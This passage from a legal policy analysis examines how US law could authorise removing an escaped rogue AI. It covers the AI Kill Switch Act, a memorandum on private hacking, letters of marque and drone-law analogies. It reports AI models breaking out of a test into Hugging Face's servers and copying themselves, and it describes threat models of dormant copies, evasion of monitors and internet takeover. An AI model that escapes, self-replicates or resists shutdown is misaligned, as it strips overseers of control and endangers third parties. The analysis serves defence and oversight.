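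Section 1030(f) also covers state and local police, but only federal officers and prosecutors can request a warrant under Rule 41. A detective in Ohio who traced an AI to a cloud machine in Oregon would need help from the cloud company, Oregon police or a federal partner.

The exemption in section 1030(f) covers intelligence agencies and law-enforcement agencies such as the FBI, but not some other federal bodies with relevant expertise. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, would need consent or a new exemption to enter a hospital's computer. The armed forces are not covered either, although Congress has separately authorized them to conduct cyber operations.

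Private defenders would need the broadest exemptions. A developer pursuing its escaped model, or a security firm able to remove it from someone else's computer, would need permission to enter that computer, stop or delete the model and, in some cases, read its messages. They might not need a new law if, as Stener argues, police can extend their own authority to them. If the model were running on a server abroad, Congress could not exempt any of them from that country's law.

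## Powers proposed in 2026 against rogue AI and foreign hackers

In July and August 2026, members of Congress and President Trump proposed two kinds of power relevant to rogue AI. One would let the government order a developer to shut down its own AI, and the other would let private companies hack foreign criminals. If an AI escaped from an American laboratory into a hospital's computer, neither power would clearly let anyone remove it without the hospital's consent.

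### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which also contains the drone exemption in section 124n. The bill would apply to a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and offers it to others, for example as a hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

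The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would revise these definitions by rule every year. As written, the definitions exclude a laboratory that keeps all its models to itself, however powerful they are, because it has no outside users and earns nothing from them.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing the model or switching an operation that depends on it to an earlier version. For example, a hospital that used the model to schedule surgery would probably rather switch to an older version than lose access entirely.

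The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that at least one of these things had happened:

- The AI sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The AI did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The AI hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
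- The AI pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Loss of control is by far the broadest trigger. Its definition does not require any damage, and taken literally it would cover a customer-service chatbot that began recommending a rival's products. The bill's own examples are more serious, such as an AI gaining unauthorized access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The main safeguard is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

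This breadth partly makes up for another limit. The bill allows an order only after an incident has occurred, whereas officials may stop a drone because of a credible threat. Since an AI can pursue the wrong goal long before it hurts anyone, the Secretary could often still act in time.

### Whether the bill would have covered the July intrusion

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to incidents such as the intrusion into Hugging Face, but the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a structured test of their hacking ability, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not cover that intrusion.

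The exclusion is probably best read as ending when the models left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown would have good reason to argue that the exclusion still applied. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly.

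The reporting deadline is also generous. A company would have 15 days to report an incident once it became aware of it, whereas police who stop a drone have 48 hours. In July, OpenAI took at least nine days to connect its models to the intrusion. If it had then used the full 15 days, the Secretary might not have learned of the incident until 24 days after the models were inside Hugging Face's servers.

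### How a shutdown order would work

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their agreement or a judge's. The order could require a full shutdown or a milder measure. It could also suspend individual accounts that the Secretary thought posed a risk of breaking the law or the service's terms.

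The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify this, inspecting the site if necessary. Preserving the weights is sensible because investigators could study the model and the company would have less reason to demand compensation for a destroyed asset.

A company that disagreed with an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no limit on how long an order lasts, so a company could lose months of business before a court ruled.

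The maximum civil penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum $500 million in revenue would owe all of it after 25 days. A much richer company might find it cheaper to pay for a few days than to switch off its main product, but the Attorney General could also sue to enforce the order.

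### What an order could not reach

The AI Kill Switch Act would not exempt anyone from criminal law. It has no "notwithstanding" clause, and the investigations it allows abroad must be "consistent with applicable law".

An order would reliably stop one of the four copies in the earlier example, the one on the developer's server, and probably also the one on the rented cloud machine if the developer was renting it. It would not help with the copies on the hospital's hijacked computer or the server abroad, because CISA would gain no right to enter either machine and the developer would still risk prosecution if it broke in.

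Hamza Chaudhry of FLI, a group that campaigns on AI risks, supported the bill partly because, in controlled tests, advanced models had tried to copy themselves onto outside servers. An order could stop a developer's model before it did this. If the model had already copied itself, someone would still have to find the copy and get permission to remove it.

The government has already taken commercial models offline without this bill. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The shutdown was a side effect of an export rule and depended on a gap in Anthropic's systems that the company could fix, so a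 power written specifically to shut models down would be more dependable.

Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It appears not to have advanced as of 5 December. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Broader proposals to regulate AI

Three larger proposals would give new powers to the Commerce Department instead of Homeland Security. Transformer, a publication about AI, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

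Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Both proposals, like Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would leave stronger state laws in force.

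Requiring approval before release would have done little to prevent the July intrusion, because the model mainly responsible was a research model being tested. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the intrusion sooner. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would help a victim such as Hugging Face, which might struggle to prove that any human intended the break-in. The rule would provide compensation after the damage, but would not by itself let the victim pursue the AI onto someone else's machine.

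A British amendment concerns shutting down data centres where AI runs. Closing one could stop a copy of an AI that its developer could not control, but might also cut off every other customer there.

### The August memorandum on private hackers

The measures aimed at foreign criminals go further, because they could involve breaking into other people's computers. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which President Trump signed on 12 August, directs the Justice and Homeland Security Departments to set up a programme in which vetted American companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups.

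The companies could secretly enter a group's computers to collect information, and could disrupt or destroy its systems and data. One official from each department would run the programme, and a company would need written approval before each operation. The officials could not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The departments could also require each company to put up at least $1 million, which it would forfeit if it broke its contract.

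These conditions make the programme more like government contracting than hacking back. A bank that had just been robbed could pass information to an approved company, but the company would still have to propose an operation and wait for permission.

The programme could cover a rogue AI only in unusual cases. Its targets must be foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans, so it could cover an AI run by a ransomware gang in another country. It would not cover an AI that had escaped from a laboratory in California, since that AI is neither foreign nor a criminal group. A company that accidentally targeted a computer in the United States would have to stop and report the mistake, so the same approval would not let it pursue even a foreign gang's AI onto an American hospital's computers.

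### Whether the law-enforcement exception covers contractors

The memorandum requires officials to comply with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it defines surveillance operations as entering computers "without authorization", which the Act prohibits. A president cannot waive a criminal statute by memorandum, so the programme must rely on an existing exception.

The programme would most obviously rely on section 1030(f), the law-enforcement exception. The memorandum uses similar wording, placing the programme within "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations carried out by Federal law enforcement". Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, conclude that it seems designed to use the exception. They add that no court has directly decided whether the exception protects private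 companies working for the government.

Section 1030(f) arguably protects these companies because it covers an agency's activity, regardless of who types the commands. ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational* notes that the exception does not require an agency's employees to carry out the activity. If the Justice Department chooses a target, approves the method in writing and supervises a contractor, the operation is plausibly the department's own. The FCC decided to protect police chiefs who jam drones, and these companies look more like federal agents than those chiefs do, because a police chief decides when to act.

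The best argument against reading section 1030(f) to cover contractors is that Congress has named them in similar laws. The exception to the Wiretap Act's ban on interception equipment names government contractors, as does the Defense Department's drone exemption, and Congress added contractors to section 124n in 2025. Section 1030(f) names only agencies. A prosecutor could argue that Congress mentions contractors when it wants to protect them, though a company could reply that Congress sometimes does so only to remove doubt.

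Even if contractors qualify, the activity must still be "lawfully authorized". A Rule 41 warrant would not reach most of the programme's targets, because they will be on foreign servers, so the departments would have to rely on their general powers to investigate crime. Cooper and Chertoff treat the need for a court's approval as an open question.

The argument for coverage seems somewhat stronger as long as a company does only what an official has approved, but it quickly weakens if the company goes further. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an AI agent that bypassed its limits or human oversight would, by definition, be acting outside the government's supervision. A company that used an AI agent against criminals could therefore lose its best legal defence when the agent went rogue.

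The memorandum is also unclear about who would access the foreign computers. It says that companies will conduct operations, but the clause on approvals refers to operations by the two departments' own personnel. ComplexDiscovery notes that a company would face a much smaller problem under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it only found targets and built tools.

### The risks that remain for companies

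The memorandum has no immunity clause and creates no enforceable rights, so Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* (2026) overstates its protection in saying that it "purports to provide federal prosecution immunity". The Justice Department is still unlikely to prosecute a company for an operation it approved. But federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, long enough for a new administration to read section 1030(f) differently.

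Companies could also face civil claims. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year, among other harms. If a contractor wrecked a server that criminals had hijacked from an innocent business, the business could plausibly sue. The contractor could argue that the exception makes the whole operation lawful, but no court has tested that argument.

State and foreign laws are also a problem. Congress expressly protected certified police from state law when they stop drones, but the president could not give these companies the same protection. Cooper and Chertoff write that federal officers have some immunity from state prosecution, but that it is unclear whether private actors do. A foreign court has no reason to accept an American official's written approval as a defence.

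Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects executives at companies large enough to matter to refuse to take such poorly defined risks. The history of drone defence supports this view, because federal agencies hesitated to buy jammers when the law was uncertain. A company with shareholders and foreign offices has more to lose than an agency does.

The military is seeking clearer authority for similar work. Contractors may supply it with hacking tools but do not currently carry out the hacking themselves, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026). The Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would let them do some of it directly, under what Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) describes as a pilot programme. The proposal is modest evidence that lawmakers think a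 contract alone does not give contractors enough authority to hack.

### The procedures due in October

The memorandum gave the two programme directors 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to write operating procedures. Officials may approve only operations that comply with those procedures.

No public version of the procedures had appeared by 5 December. Officials may still have met the deadline, because the memorandum does not require publication and part of the procedures must follow a classified annex. But four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still moving to fill leadership posts. Payment and legal protection for companies were also unresolved. If the posts included the two directors, the procedures were probably late.

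The directors must send a first status report to two White House officials by about 8 February 2027, but the memorandum does not require them to publish that either. The rules for police who stop drones are public, so a police chief can read the conditions before paying for training, but a company considering this programme may learn its conditions only while negotiating a contract.

### Letters of marque

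Governments once issued letters of marque to let private ships attack foreign vessels and keep a share of what they captured. The Constitution lets Congress grant them. The Senate's *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* would revive them for hackers.

Under the bill, the president could commission private people and companies to disrupt or seize property abroad that belongs to a "designated cyberthreat", meaning a foreign individual, group or entity that the president has held responsible for cyberattacks on Americans and listed in a public registry. Commissioned hackers could use malware but could not knowingly target US citizens or entities. They would have to post a bond and keep a log of their activities for at least five years.

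Unlike the memorandum, the bill does not require an official to approve each operation. It also lets the president decide whether to issue guidance on qualifications. One letter could therefore cover a long campaign by hackers whom nobody closely supervises, which makes attacks on the wrong computer more likely.

The bill's protection from liability is broader than anything in the memorandum but still incomplete. It bars any "cause of action" against the holder of a letter for an act the letter expressly authorizes. That phrase normally refers to civil lawsuits, not criminal prosecutions, and the bill does not expressly set aside the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A court would probably not convict someone for using malware that Congress had allowed the president to authorize, but the sponsors could remove the doubt with one "notwithstanding" clause, as Congress did for drones.

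The bill would be a poor tool against rogue AI. An escaped American model is not a foreign threat, and probably no AI counts as an "entity". The president would also have to list the target publicly, and the AI could move before that happened. The bounties come from recovered assets, so a hacker would earn none for deleting an AI that had stolen no money.

Senator Mike Lee introduced the Senate version, S. 5000, and Representative Tim Burchett introduced the House version, H.R. 9697, on 15 July. ComplexDiscovery reported that the bills went to the foreign affairs committees of both chambers. Congress does not appear to have passed either bill by early December, and both will expire at the end of the current Congress unless it passes them.

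The table compares these measures with section 124n, the only one that is a statute in force and specifies which criminal laws it sets aside.

| Measure | Who acts | Trigger | Permitted acts | Laws lifted | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 124n, federal | Homeland Security and Justice personnel | A credible threat to a covered facility or asset, or a need to enforce the law or protect the public | Six actions, from tracking a drone to destroying it | Six named federal laws | 30 September 2031 |
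| Section 124n, police | Certified state and local officers | A credible threat | The same six actions | The same six laws, and state and local laws | 31 December 2031 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The developer, on Homeland Security's order | A covered incident, such as loss of control | Restricting or shutting down the developer's own AI | None | None |
| August 2026 memorandum | Vetted companies under federal supervision | Written approval to target a foreign cybercrime group | Entering, disrupting or destroying the group's systems | None; appears to rely on section 1030(f) | None |
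| Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act (bill) | Private hackers with a presidential commission | The president's designation of a foreign cyberthreat | Hacking the target and seizing its assets abroad | No named criminal law; bars lawsuits over authorized acts | None |

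## What separate exemptions for AI defence would leave uncovered

If Congress copied section 124n for AI, the new law would let the FBI, CISA and the Defense Department find, isolate, take over or delete a rogue AI that posed a credible threat to listed systems, such as federal networks, hospitals, banks and the power grid. It would exempt those agencies from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Wiretap Act and the Pen/Trap statute, and it would expire in 2031. Nobody seems to have published work comparing the drone exemptions with defence against rogue AI, so this hypothetical law and the test of it are original analysis.

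The test case is an AI that escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto 3,000 machines, including a hospital's server, hundreds of home routers, rented cloud machines and computers in 20 countries. Nothing like this has happened yet. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI has already broken out of a test environment and broken into other systems, but treats full escape as hypothetical.

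It is plausible, though. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 models, and 11 copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". This is good evidence that some models can copy themselves, but weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Vishal Misra, a computing professor, replied that recent rogue agents had done "exactly what they were trained to do" in badly secured test environments (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday*). Misra may be right about the cause, but an AI that spread while pursuing an assigned goal would be just as hard to remove.

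### A law missing from the list

Exemptions from three laws would probably not be enough. The Stored Communications Act, which section 124n also omits, would still restrict access to files that the AI kept in a cloud account. This would slow an investigation but not stop it, because police can get a warrant for such files. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) notes that prosecutors used a warrant in 2023 to obtain customer information about the infrastructure of Qakbot, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that someone controls remotely).

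Investigators would also want to capture and study a copy of the AI. A security firm that did this for them might face a claim of taking the developer's trade secrets. The firm would also risk liability under state computer-crime laws unless Congress overrode them, as it did for police who stop drones.

A more serious gap is that exemptions would not let officials order anyone else to help, because an exemption only excuses what officials do themselves. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could cut a rogue AI's electricity both quickly and lawfully. Waiving three laws on computers and communications would not let the FBI order a utility to disconnect a data centre. Even a valid order might fail, because in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their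 grid connection.

### Machines that no agency protects

A list of sites makes some sense for drones, because a drone usually has to come near a site to threaten it. An AI can attack a hospital from anywhere, using machines that are not on any list. *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* (Edgar, 2024) describes how hackers backed by China hid their traffic behind hundreds of American home and small-office routers. The routers were old Cisco and Netgear models whose makers no longer issued security updates. Congress seems unlikely to list them as critical systems.

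Careful drafting could solve part of this problem. Section 124n limits what officials may protect, but it does not require the drone to be directly above the protected site. An AI law could likewise let agents enter an unlisted router if a copy of the AI on it was attacking a listed hospital.

Action against a dormant copy of a rogue AI would be harder to justify than action against an active one. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI under containment might install dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when defenders relaxed. A government agent who found one on a dentist's computer would struggle to say which listed system it threatened.

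A dormant copy of a rogue AI could also outlast a temporary exemption. The Sality botnet survived for 23 years, partly because infected machines passed instructions among themselves, according to Kapko (2026) in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*. If an exemption expired after five years, or lapsed for six weeks as the drone power did in 2025, a dormant copy could become active while agencies lacked the exemption they needed to act against it.

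### Private defenders who see the attack first

Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion on its own servers, and the next victim of a rogue AI may well be a company too. The hypothetical law would give such a company no new power, just as the drone laws give none to refinery owners.

Roberto Baldoni, who founded Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, proposed in an article for CEPA, a policy institute, that governments set thresholds in advance and that companies then be allowed to take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, such as revoking access or suspending an AI. Public authorities would handle anything beyond those limits. American companies can already do most of what Baldoni would allow, so they would benefit mainly from knowing when the government expected them to act. A security firm that wanted to clean the hospital's server without permission would still have to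 wait for an official.

Companies can also go to court. In 2020 Microsoft obtained a preliminary injunction to disrupt the Trickbot botnet, relying partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A company could try the same approach against a rogue AI, but it is less clear whom to sue when no person is directing the attack.

### Models that no developer controls

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, points out that a power to switch models off works fully only when a company hosts the model, since nobody can recall weights after release. An exemption would be better than the AI Kill Switch Act in this respect, because government agents would act on the computer running the AI and would not need the developer's help.

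But agents would have trouble telling which copies of a model to delete. When the FBI removes malware, it can assume that every copy is unwanted. The weights of a rogue open-weight model could be identical to those on a student's laptop, with only the instructions and surrounding software differing. Agents would have to examine how each copy was behaving, which would be slower and more intrusive than searching for a known file.

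Maldonado argues that the best time to intervene is before publication, when a developer can still withhold a dangerous model. That seems right for future models, but intervening then does nothing about models people have already downloaded.

### Servers abroad

Congress could not waive the laws of the other 19 countries in the test case. The FBI had this problem with the worldwide botnet of hijacked routers that Edgar describes, and it deleted the malware only from routers in the United States. An exemption could do harm if an agency read it as permission to enter foreign machines, because another government might mistake the entry for an attack.

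Baldoni proposes that the United States and its European allies agree on compatible procedures for containing an AI and deploying defensive software. Police in all of these countries could then clean the machines on their own territory at the same time. An AI could still keep copies in countries that had not joined the agreement.

### Defensive AI that acts before an official can

The rule for police drone defence requires an officer to give each command, which could be much too slow against an AI. Delay is already a problem for drone defence in Europe. Research based on 23 interviews, reported in The Strategist, found that defenders could not lawfully deploy their equipment in the few minutes between identifying a drone and having to respond.

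When a monitor warns of dangerous behaviour in OpenAI's own systems, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The company wants shutdown to become fully automatic in severe cases. It needs nobody's permission to shut down its own systems, but the legal difficulty starts when defensive software has to enter other people's computers.

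In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers two tools for countering a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would follow the rogue AI onto each machine and delete it. Either tool might enter thousands of computers whose owners did nothing wrong. An exemption for officers and employees would not clearly cover those entries if software chose the targets.

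Vermeer's larger doubt is technical. A hunter/killer AI with strict limits might lose to a rogue AI that had none, but removing those limits might let the hunter/killer AI escape control too. Its one important advantage would be computing power, since the government could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal whatever it could find.

Congress could approve some automatic actions in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes setting limits beforehand on where, when and against what types of target an autonomous system may act, so that its authority ends at those limits even if it loses contact with its operators. This would work best for a defensive program that stayed on one machine. The same work lists self-copying agents as a separate danger, because copies may keep acting after their operators recall the original.

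Gruetzemacher's framework recommends automatic circuit-breakers when AI systems get out of control by accident. These are designed for a quick reset, like a halt in stock trading. If an AI deliberately resists, the framework recommends that officials authorize each step of escalation. An AI law could similarly let software disconnect an infected machine at once but require an official to approve deletion. Even disconnection would need exceptions, since a hospital might be using the machine to monitor patients.

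### Where the drone comparison fails

A drone is one object, usually in one place for a few minutes, and the danger largely ends when it lands. A rogue AI could run on 3,000 machines, and removing it from 2,999 of them might achieve very little. Edgar writes that in 2011 the FBI cut the number of American computers infected by the Coreflood botnet from almost 800,000 to under 100,000 by asking internet providers to warn their customers. That was a good result against ordinary malware, but the same reduction would not be enough against an AI that could spread again from the remaining computers.

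Anthropic gave a related warning in October that AI running on hijacked devices would have no central point to shut off. An expert quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut* (2026) saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the warning. The criticism may be fair about how soon this could happen, but the fact that Sality has lasted so long supports the claim that such networks are hard to stop.

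Damage to third parties' property is also a bigger problem in AI defence than in counter-drone work. An officer who destroys a smuggler's drone mainly damages the smuggler's property, but an agent who makes a mistake while deleting a rogue AI may damage machines that belong to a hospital.

Officers can usually seize a dangerous drone in public airspace without a warrant because the danger is urgent. But even with an exemption for AI defence, agents would generally need a warrant to enter the private computer where an AI was running. With that warrant, the FBI would probably already be covered by section 1030(f), so the exemption would add little to its authority. The exemption would help CISA and the Defense Department more, but mostly in emergencies, when the Constitution does not require a warrant.

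The comparison with drones can also make AI defence look harder than it is. The owner of a hijacked computer may consent to help, and the computer often stays infected for weeks, which gives defenders time to go to a judge that they wouldn't have with a drone above a stadium.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

An officer can jam a drone without knowing who is flying it. In a rogue AI attack, however, officials may be unable to choose a response until they know who or what is behind it, which was a central finding of *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) on four exercises that began in spring 2025.

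Each exercise lasted two hours. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and the participants played senior officials who had to advise the president. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who had done it. The scenario then moved forward a week, and the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

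In the first half, all four groups argued about whether China was to blame. If it was, participants wanted to prepare for a conflict, for example over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, but some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

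Separate exemptions for selected agencies, as in counter-drone law, would suit AI defence poorly. If Congress gave one agency power over foreign hackers and a different agency power over rogue AI, officials might not know for days which kind of attacker they faced, and so which agency could act. A law that based the power to act on the danger to the victim, as the original test in section 124n did, would avoid that delay.

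Participants also said they would need a response plan before a crisis, and that the United States had not done the thinking to write one. They wanted to find infected systems, track them and shut them down selectively, but they doubted the government could do so. It did not know which systems were most at risk, and it would depend on companies for information and access. When participants looked for a list of infrastructure to protect, they fell back on Homeland Security's broad critical-infrastructure sectors.

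RAND drew seven capabilities and five plans from the discussions. None was new legislation, and the closest was rules of engagement for an AI that no state controls. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) identifies the same gap, arguing that traditional defence planning assumes human opponents. Some participants in two exercises also thought that civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. An exemption limited to federal agencies would leave civilians who destroyed such machines open to prosecution.

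The exercises are better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in one group. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but they were given a scenario in which the AI had already spread around the world.

### When an AI has already spread worldwide

Vermeer, who also worked on the exercises, wrote a paper on what the United States could do alone and at short notice in that situation. Besides defensive AI, it covers setting off nuclear explosions in space and shutting down the internet.

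The nuclear explosions would produce electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings might still shield many computers, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike.

The government could try to shut down the internet by disabling the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine are headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The government could instead try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic, but most of them are probably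 foreign. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread this far. If so, no exemption would help much at that stage, because the main obstacles are technical. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, so its conclusion does not cover an AI running on a few known machines. The choice of law matters most before the AI spreads beyond those machines.

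### Three ways to write the law

Congress could pass separate exemptions, give the president one general emergency power, or make court warrants faster and broader. The table shows how each design would handle the gaps in the imaginary law.

| Gap | Separate exemptions | General emergency power | Fast court warrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law missing from the list | Remains | Closed, if the power overrides all other laws | Mostly closed for federal police |
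| Unlisted machines | Remains | Closed | Closed, if agents may follow the AI |
| Private defenders | Remains, unless Congress names them | Closed, if the president may authorize them | Partly closed, if they work under police direction |
| Open-weight models | Partly closed; agents must still identify rogue copies | The same | The same |
| Servers abroad | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Action before an official can approve it | Remains, if an officer must give each command | Closed on paper | Partly closed, if a judge approves the method in advance |

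The best argument for separate exemptions is that they force Congress to decide in public who may break which laws. An agency that knows its powers can buy equipment and train staff before a crisis. A mistake in one exemption also does limited damage, since it covers only some officials. But narrow powers can grow. In 2025 Congress let federal agents stop drones simply to enforce the law, and a similar change for AI could let agents enter private computers even when no listed system is under threat. Separate agencies can also get in each other's way, as the El Paso closure showed.

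A general emergency power would suit a danger nobody can describe in advance. The president could act against an AI on any American machine without first working out which agency, law or site was involved. Congress has overridden all other laws for a narrow purpose before, when it let officials help other countries stop drug flights.

The export order of June 2026 shows how officials might misuse such a power. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Anthropic took two models offline within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but called the order "standardless". The administration said one model's safeguards had a grave flaw, while Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and other public models had the same weaknesses. According to Maldonado, the government presented its evidence only orally and never published a standard for what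 triggered the order or what satisfied its concerns. British lawmakers said hospitals had been using one of the models when it went offline.

Maldonado wants written notice, a chance to respond, deadlines and an appeal before the government switches off a hosted model. War on the Rocks published a proposal for a permanent AI security agency with purpose-built emergency powers and protection against capture by special interests. These safeguards are better suited to a dispute with a company than to an AI that has escaped. If the government notified the owner of an infected computer, the AI on that computer might read the notice.

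Fast warrants have the advantage of review by an independent judge, and they can cover any private computer in the country. The operation against the Kelihos botnet, a network of tens of thousands of infected computers with no central controller, is an encouraging precedent. The Congressional Research Service explains that the FBI, under a series of warrants, fed false routing information into the network until the infected computers communicated only with a server the FBI controlled. This method would be less dependable against a capable AI, which might notice the deception.

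Congress would have to change the rules to let agents follow an AI onto new machines and act when no human had committed a crime. An earlier bill, the International Cybercrime Prevention Act, would have let prosecutors seek an injunction against actual or imminent damage to at least 100 computers within a year. That would have helped against an attack in preparation, but prosecutors would still have had to show a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

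Warrants can be abused too. Bloomberg Law's *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice* argues that warrants are meant for gathering evidence, not cleaning victims' computers. Edgar adds that one judge can approve deleting code from machines across the country. If Congress outlawed strong encryption, prosecutors could use the same theory to delete encryption software from people's phones.

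Edgar would replace these warrants with a special court procedure. The government could act only on devices hijacked from innocent owners, and could not interfere with their normal functions or copy other data. Judges could take independent technical advice, and the government would have to report any mistakes to the court. The procedure would need some changes for AI, since investigators would want to copy the AI itself and might have to disconnect a machine.

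With those changes, a court procedure looks like the best of the three designs for an AI on machines that investigators can identify. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that, when companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. The main weakness is that agents may not have enough evidence for a judge in the first few hours. Congress could let them isolate a machine immediately and apply for approval within 48 hours, as the Wiretap Act allows for some emergency interceptions. Agents would have to reconnect the machine if the judge refused, and could not delete anything until the judge agreed.
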